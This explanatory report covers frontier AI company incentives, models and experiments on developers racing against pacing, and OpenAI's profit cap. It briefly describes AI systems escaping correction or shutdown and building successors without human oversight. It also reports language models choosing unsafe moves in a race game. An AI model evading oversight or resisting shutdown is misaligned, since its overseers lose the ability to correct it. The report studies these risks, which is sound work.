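# AI Company Incentives and the Futures Competition Leaves Open

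## What AI companies compete for, and which futures are in question

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They spend billions of dollars on computing to train large models on text, code and other data, and earn the money back by selling chatbot subscriptions and charging businesses for each use. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached are called frontier developers. They compete hard, and many of their own employees think the competition is dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories conceded that no company was in a position to slow down alone. Advanced AI could lead to good or terrible long-run futures,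 and competition could rule out the good ones without anyone choosing that.

### The developers, and what being first is worth

The leading US developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. They compete with Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company, which now also trains AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three US "frontier champions" against dozens of strong Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists the main Chinese developers as the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of these Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, which makes it hard to earn money from the models. China's six leading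 AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gives the standard business reasons for AI companies to hurry. The first company to market can keep its methods secret, win customers who then find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and research talent before its rivals do.

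AI companies' customers are worth a great deal to them and can leave. Anthropic charges mostly by use, and its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Investors' money goes to the same leading companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This money also gives companies a new reason to hurry because, as Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, a company with a huge valuation has to keep producing better models to justify it. As for staff, 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more and more of them now stay there to work.

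The last prize, a model good enough to help build the next one, is peculiar to this industry. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching the point of building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The 80% figure is Anthropic's own count, and writing code is only part of research, so it doesn't show that research goes five times faster. But if recursive self-improvement does begin, a small lead could grow by itself, and being first would be worth far more than it is in most markets.

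### The money

Anthropic's figures are the best for any of these companies, because it had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited interim periods, so the rows below for 2023 to 2025 are the audited ones. Those rows and the figures for the first half of 2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The third quarter comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures reached the press through an unnamed person familiar with an investor presentation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) collects them.

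| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | Interim, unaudited |
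| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | Interim, unaudited |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Press report, unnamed source |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, so the gap between the last two rows is approximate. OpenAI's growth has been uneven. Its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, but its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

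Spending on data centres is an order of magnitude larger than all of this revenue. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up four companies' own forecasts of their capital spending in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, or $720–740 billion in all. These forecasts are unaudited and include some spending on things other than data centres. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion for 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

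Investors do push back against AI companies, but over cost. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter reports, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, and Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash in the quarter than they took in. A company can answer that complaint by earning more from its models sooner, which does nothing for safety.

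### How close the race is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one can convert a gap in points into a rough gap in time.

The gap among US companies is tiny. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has held it for much more than three months. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported. One point is less than four weeks of progress at the usual rate, and it may not reflect a real difference, since the margin of error on a single model's score can span nearly three points.

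According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. At the usual rate, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month figure makes the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the best Chinese models only about 3% behind. That can be true without contradicting Epoch, because a gap of eight points out of 160 is only 5% but still represents months of work.

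The lag could widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. It may also already be longer than it looks, because US companies often use their best models internally for months before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average to account for this. According to the same article, the top US companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies appear to make up about half of that by following closely, mainly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Askell and colleagues had already conceded in 2019 that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they get the pioneers' research for free, and that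 a weak first-mover advantage would also weaken the case for racing.

These months are the usual measure of how much the US could slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can pace AI (slow capability growth, without stopping, so that safety work keeps up) only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and if there is no answer, no lead will ever be large enough for the US to slow down.

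### What normally makes companies careful

Many industries are competitive without being reckless, and Askell and colleagues explain why. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one. If a product hurts someone, its maker may have to pay damages. Regulators can fine a company or delay a release, and a company loses the trust of customers and staff after a bad accident. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they still test their drugs, most plausibly because carelessness would expose them to all of these losses.

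With AI each of the four has a weak spot.

Customers can't judge how safe an AI product is. A passenger can't inspect an aircraft's software, and a neural network is even harder to inspect. Even its developer may be overconfident about it. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor plan when the first failure might be irreversible. And the person harmed is often not the buyer. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending, the bias harms the defendant, not the court. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and companies spend too little on preventing it because it doesn't affect their sales.

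Liability is supposed to fix that by making the company pay for the harm it causes. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the most it could pay is $100 billion. Then a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage costs it no more than one that does $100 billion. If the chance of the larger disaster is 1%, removing that chance is worth $100 billion to the world and $1 billion to the company. If the harm is bad enough, there may also be no working court to hear the claim.

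Regulation can take effect before harm occurs, so it is the better tool for irreparable damage. But it needs officials who understand the technology, and Askell and colleagues worried that regulators would be too slow and that companies would move to the country with the loosest rules.

Reputation gives companies a reason to behave well when they expect to deal with the same people for years. It can even produce a race to the top, in which competitors copy each other's safety practices to win staff, customers or public approval. But people who are harmed and aren't customers can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. A good reputation is also worth little if a sudden leap in capability decides the competition before the company can benefit from it.

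An AI company that trims its safety testing to move faster pushes its rivals down the ranking, which gives them a reason to trim theirs. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others might. Formal models of it go back to at least 2016. The companies end up ranked roughly as they would have been anyway, but with more dangerous systems. Any one developer's speed also raises the risk of catastrophe for all of them and for everyone else.

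Askell and colleagues analysed companies as if they cared only about profit, but said they didn't believe this and warned that treating companies this way can help make it true. The people who run these companies do have other motives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised the company would not bend "to either business or political pressure". This is a unilateral commitment, one a company makes whatever its rivals do, and Anthropic will have to keep it despite the forces described above.

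### The futures in question

A reachable future is an outcome that some sequence of choices could produce when each company and state acts on the incentives it has. If every developer would have to give up the race out of pure goodwill, and keep to that for decades, the outcome isn't reachable in this sense. A future that depends on a law may be, provided that legislators have their own reasons to pass it and companies have reasons to obey. Incentives can change, so the set of reachable futures changes with them. Five kinds of outcome come up again and again:

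- Loss of control to AI. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, fails in systems too capable for people to correct or shut down.
- Rule by one company or state. Somebody gets far enough ahead in AI to overpower all the others, and a very small group ends up in charge of everyone else.
- A few rival powers. Several states or companies hold advanced AI and none can defeat the rest, so they bargain, threaten and possibly fight.
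- Broad competition in which people lose influence. The AI systems do as they're told and nobody seizes power, but companies and governments that rely on AI instead of people keep beating those that don't, until people hardly matter to how things run.
- A plural world in which people keep their influence. Many groups with different values share power, and ordinary people still have a real say.

While the top US companies are only weeks apart, none of them is in a position to rule the rest, which is good for the second item on this list. But a close race is bad for the first item, because Askell and colleagues cite research on long-running technology races in which the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. Recursive self-improvement could upset both conclusions by turning a lead of weeks into one of years.

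Any episode in this competition, such as a company's promise, a product or a proposed law, raises the questions of what the incentive rewarded, what counteracted it, and which futures the episode made more or less likely. The last question is the hardest to answer, because making one bad outcome less likely can make another more likely. For example, an agency strong enough to halt every developer in the world would make loss of control less likely, but whoever captured that agency would be close to ruling alone.

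## Models and experiments on racing between developers

Profit-seeking companies might slow down without a law forcing them to, but that depends on what each expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. In the simplest model, each of two companies either races or holds back, developing its systems only as fast as it can make them safe.

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. If either races, there is also a risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows company A's average payoff at two levels of that risk. The numbers are only an illustration.

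| Company A | Company B | A's payoff if the risk is 10% | A's payoff if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Holds back | 72 | 40 |
| Holds back | Races | 18 | 10 |
| Races | Races | 45 | 25 |

At a 10% risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 72 instead of 50 if B holds back, and 45 instead of 18 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 45, although they would each get 50 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

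At a 50% risk, racing alone brings only 40, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. A company that trusts its rival to hold back now wants to hold back too, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because slowing down next to a racer brings 10 instead of 25. To hold back, the companies need to trust each other, but they don't need to be altruistic. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to this one at a risk of 37.5%, where racing alone brings exactly 50.

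So calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is partly a claim about how dangerous the race is. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the label and lets readers set their own estimate of the chance of doom with sliders. The table counts only the companies' losses, so two purely profit-seeking companies would still race at a 10% chance of disaster, even if the disaster were human extinction.

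### Teams that choose once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team decides once how many precautions to take. A team finishes sooner if it is more skilled or takes fewer precautions. The model assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world, so the first team to finish wins everything that matters.

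*Racing to the precipice* finds that, in equilibrium, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Enmity is how much a team minds another team winning. Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 100 and a disaster at zero. If it values a rival's safe victory at 90, it would prefer that outcome to winning with more than a 10% chance of disaster. If it values the rival's safe victory at only 20, it will accept up to an 80% chance of disaster to win. This is one reason to worry about describing AI as a contest between good and evil countries.

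The paper reports the surprising result that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other. A plausible reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how many precautions it must drop to get ahead, while a team without that information might drop none.

Real developers release a new model every few months, look at what the others have released, and choose again, rather than choosing only once. Being first has also had little lasting effect so far.

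### When pacing can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each change their speed of development at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A company's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The hazard is the same whichever company is ahead.

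A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Because α is larger than β, both companies gain when both advance. Racing means advancing at full speed forever. Pacing means that both companies move along the threshold at speed *g*, though a leader may first wait for the other to catch up.

The comparison is easiest when the hazard has the same value, λ, everywhere above the threshold. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate *a* is worth 1/(*r* − *a* + λ) today, where *r* is the rate at which the company discounts the future. If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β, so each company's future is worth

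1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

If both pace, capability rises at *g* instead of one, profits grow at *g*(α − β), and the hazard is zero. Each company's future is then worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both companies get from racing, so pacing is worthwhile when the yearly hazard is at least as large as the extra yearly growth. If racing added 30 percentage points a year to both companies' growth, the hazard would have to be 0.3 a year, or about a one-in-four chance of disaster every year. That condition is very hard to meet in an industry where one company's revenue rose roughly twelvefold in 2025. The model overstates how high the hazard must be, because it assumes growth continues forever and leaves out harm to anyone other than the two companies.

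The same inequality decides whether pacing can last. Suppose each company responds to any departure from pacing by racing forever. A company that breaks away then gets the racing payoff, so it stays if racing is worth less than pacing. If racing is worth more, a company can break away and secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, and no threat will hold it back. But an equilibrium with pacing doesn't rule out one with racing. There are three regions:

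- **Hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- **Hazard from there up to (1 − *g*)α.** Both are equilibria.
- **Hazard above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, in arbitrary units of time, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 to each company and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345. Both would be 16% better off pacing, but racing is also stable, because a leader facing a rival that always races loses α = 2 in the logarithm of its profit for each unit of capability it gives up and avoids only λ/(1 − *g*) = 1.8 in accumulated hazard. At a hazard of 1.1 it would avoid 2.2, so it would do better to slow down. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435, so both companies prefer to race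 even after accounting for the risk of disaster.

Voluntary pacing is therefore possible in this model without any law or goodwill, if the danger is great enough. In the middle region, each company must also expect the other to pace itself, and the profit motive alone doesn't create that expectation.

All of this assumes that each company sees immediately what the other has built. Since real developers keep new models to themselves for a while, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A cheating company can race unseen for the length of the lag and build a lead, which it keeps for good because its rival can't go faster than full speed. If the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. For the numbers above, with a hazard of 0.9, their formula gives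 a limit of about 0.61 units of time. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can hold at any lag if it is above the upper one.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from letting outsiders see their internal progress. One way is to host an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with close to an employee's access. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding about information in *Racing to the precipice*, because teams that choose only once can use what they know only to undercut each other. Companies that keep watching each other can also use it to catch cheating and respond. Frontier developers are much more like these companies, so I expect openness about capabilities to help them.

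### How much time a race costs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure a race between developers in months. The model covers a takeoff period that begins with an AI that can do machine-learning engineering by itself and ends with one that is better than human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later stage less dangerous.

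Developers hurry for two reasons. The first is a contest for a commercial prize, in which a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest only decides who gets the prize, so the developers as a group gain nothing from it. The second reason is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all, but each of three equal developers considers only its own share, one third, of the danger its speed adds.

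Gan compares racing with a common rule, a single research share for every developer, set to maximize their combined payoff.

| Case in Gan's model | Research share of computing | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
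| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule would nearly halt capability research, with developers spending less than a thousandth of their computing power on it. They would still finish in under six years because computing power in the model doubles every six months.

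Gan's formula for the arrival time *T* shows why the cut has to be so deep. If *x* is the research share,

*e*^(γ*T*) = 1 + (50%/*x*)^½ × (*e*^(18γ) − 1),

where γ is set so that research capacity doubles every 12 months. At *x* = 50% the takeoff lasts 18 months, and *e*^(18γ) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Halving the share to 25% multiplies the last bracket, 1.83, by √2, which gives 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, and research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor. So giving up half of all capability research buys only about four months. Research has diminishing returns, and a slower developer reaches the later stages with more hardware.

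The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 75% risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that three racing developers choose the 50% share. The model therefore can't show that real developers race this fast, only what follows if they do, and those results depend on the inputs. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before the hazard externality, but only 39% if Gan removes it after. Lowering the risk at full speed from 75% to 25% reduces the contest's average contribution over the two orders from 65% to 44%. If that risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes a 50% share an equilibrium. Surveys that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5–10% among AI researchers, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff,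 which should be more dangerous than average.

Gan's most important assumption is that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whether the available models are weak or strong. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, the delay would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If researchers need stronger models to learn much, a long delay at the start adds less safety than the table suggests.

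### One company's restraint, and the number of rivals

In Gan's model, if a single developer cuts research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone. A joint promise to go slower wouldn't last, because each developer would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed. When Gan raises the share every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25%, they race harder in response, and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

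In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about one company slowing down first. They model companies that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, and that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Such a commitment is hard to make credible because the company can withdraw it.

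Whether rivals respond this way depends on the size of the prize. When one of three developers drops back, the other two each have a better chance of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But they also compete more closely with each other, which rewards speed. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main case has three developers and a prize of exactly three times that amount, so a small cut by one has no effect on the others.

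The models agree more about the effect of the number of companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. Past a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. A company that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. A rule that applied to every company would remove the reason to race. These incentives would explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they continue to build it, without assuming that any of them is lying.

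Gan's result on the number of developers is less clear-cut. In the table, each developer's danger shrinks as more join, so the total stays the same at a given speed. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

Having fewer developers therefore makes loss of control less likely in these models, but it also brings the world closer to rule by one company, a danger that none of the models includes. According to the University of Chicago's account, when there are few companies, giving them more resources instead of fewer can make them safer, because they can then pursue both safety and speed. A public AI project that put safety first could also make private competitors more careful.

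Gan finds that the race would also end if every developer published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would move all the others forward and add to the danger for all of them in the same proportion. Each developer would therefore weigh the whole danger against the whole gain in time, as a common rule does, and together they would slow to the same pace as under that rule. Existing open-weight releases are far from this ideal form of open source. A company that publishes a trained model has usually had it for a while and can keep its methods and its next model secret, which gives it back a head start. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

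### People and language models in the race

Companies may not behave as the mathematical models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played two companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. It earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.

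At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose Safe can expect to earn 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 each with the 10% maximum, 27.2 with the 60% maximum and 6.8 with the 90% maximum. Always choosing Unsafe therefore leaves both players slightly better off at 10%, so there is no dilemma, but much worse off at 60% and 90%.

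The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Players chose Unsafe often in every group, and just as often with the 90% maximum as with the 60% one. The researchers had preregistered that comparison as their main test and had expected a difference. A player's general taste for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis done afterwards, and it is weak. Among players who had both just chosen Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often. This result barely reaches statistical significance when the analysis includes each player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and doesn't reach it otherwise (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate changes sign. The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race,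 the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This result also falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

The experiment is stronger evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that they panic when they fall behind. It also leaves out the most important feature of the models above, which is that one player's carelessness can ruin a rival. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The players were also individuals playing for small stakes, without boards, engineers or regulators.

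*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted those of GPT-5-nano.

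In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). The pattern reversed when a sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, with 50% for those in last place and 63% for leaders, so falling behind does not reliably lead to more unsafe choices.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that wasn't among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies or people. They are weak evidence of how careful an AI system would be when making a real decision about safety.

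### How far real companies fit the models

In Gan's model, the value of a head start matters more than almost anything else. If a lead is half as decisive, racing developers put 8% of their computing into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Today's market looks more like this weaker contest, because leads are short-lived and copying is cheap. Recursive self-improvement would make a lead more decisive, so the race could become much harder to stop just as it became more dangerous.

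The models also give every company the same estimate of the danger, but real executives disagree about it. In the payoff table, a company that puts the risk at 50% would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. A rival that puts the risk at 10% will race regardless, and the worried company then does better to race too. Evidence that both companies accept about the danger could therefore do more for pacing than either company's good intentions.

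Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies' choices don't affect how fast safety advances. In practice, frontier developers do much of the alignment research themselves and fund it by selling their models, so a pause could also slow safety work. It could instead speed that work up if a company moved its idle researchers and computers to safety. The model includes neither effect, although faster safety progress does make pacing easier to sustain in it.

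The companies in these models don't have to raise money, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs nothing and profits continue during a pause, while Gan's developers care only about what they will have at the end of the takeoff. But Anthropic needed investors to cover its losses in 2025. A company in that position can choose the pace that is best for it over the long run only if its investors agree to wait.

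## OpenAI's profit cap and the sharing of AI's gains

Starting in 2019, OpenAI had its investors agree to a cap on their returns. It left a nonprofit in control and promised the nonprofit everything above the cap. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares so that it could raise more money.

### A nonprofit that promised to step aside

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could get rich from a share in it. In Delaware, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

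In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

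This promise directly targets enmity, the reluctance to see a rival win, which makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*. But OpenAI reserved the right to decide which rivals counted as value-aligned and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise is also hard to apply when the leading companies are weeks apart, because each can claim to be the one about to succeed.

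The new principles that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in April 2026 leave out the promise to stop competing. The charter that contains it was still on OpenAI's website in June, and an agreement with California obliges the company to publish it, so Euronews (2026) went a little further than the evidence when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, but that prediction is much weaker than a commitment to stop competing.

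### How the cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the best AI systems needed far more computing power than it had planned for. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars and that no existing legal structure suited it. It created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own the rest. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

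Investors and employees signed agreements that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only board members with no financial stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor individually. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested in 2019, was not in the first round. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

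The cap was partly a safety measure. OpenAI later explained that it didn't want an incentive to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. A cap weakens that incentive only if investors have a real chance of exceeding it. Suppose a careful product release would make the $10 million stake worth $1 billion, while a hurried one has an even chance of making it worth $10 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the hurried release is worth $5 billion on average to the investor, five times as much as the careful one. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, so the investor prefers the careful release. If the possible returns were 20 times smaller, the careful release would bring $50 million and the hurried one $250 million on average. The cap would then make no difference, because even the best outcome, $500 million, is below it.

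By the same arithmetic, a low cap makes it very hard to raise money for a long shot. An investor who sees a 10% chance of a fiftyfold return, and otherwise expects to lose everything, gets back $5 on average for every $1 invested. If OpenAI caps the return at five times, the average falls to 50 cents, and the investor buys uncapped shares in a rival instead. OpenAI designed the cap for the case of enormous success, so it puts off the investors who are betting on that outcome.

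### What replaced the cap

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. It renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

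According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the deal closed on October 28, 2025, the foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own the same kind of ordinary stock, whose value can rise without limit, so the profit cap is gone. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI describes this extra equity only as "significant". According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI, and the agreement lifted old restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital.

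The foundation's control does not depend on its 26%. In a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the two sides agreed on these terms:

- The foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
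- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights.

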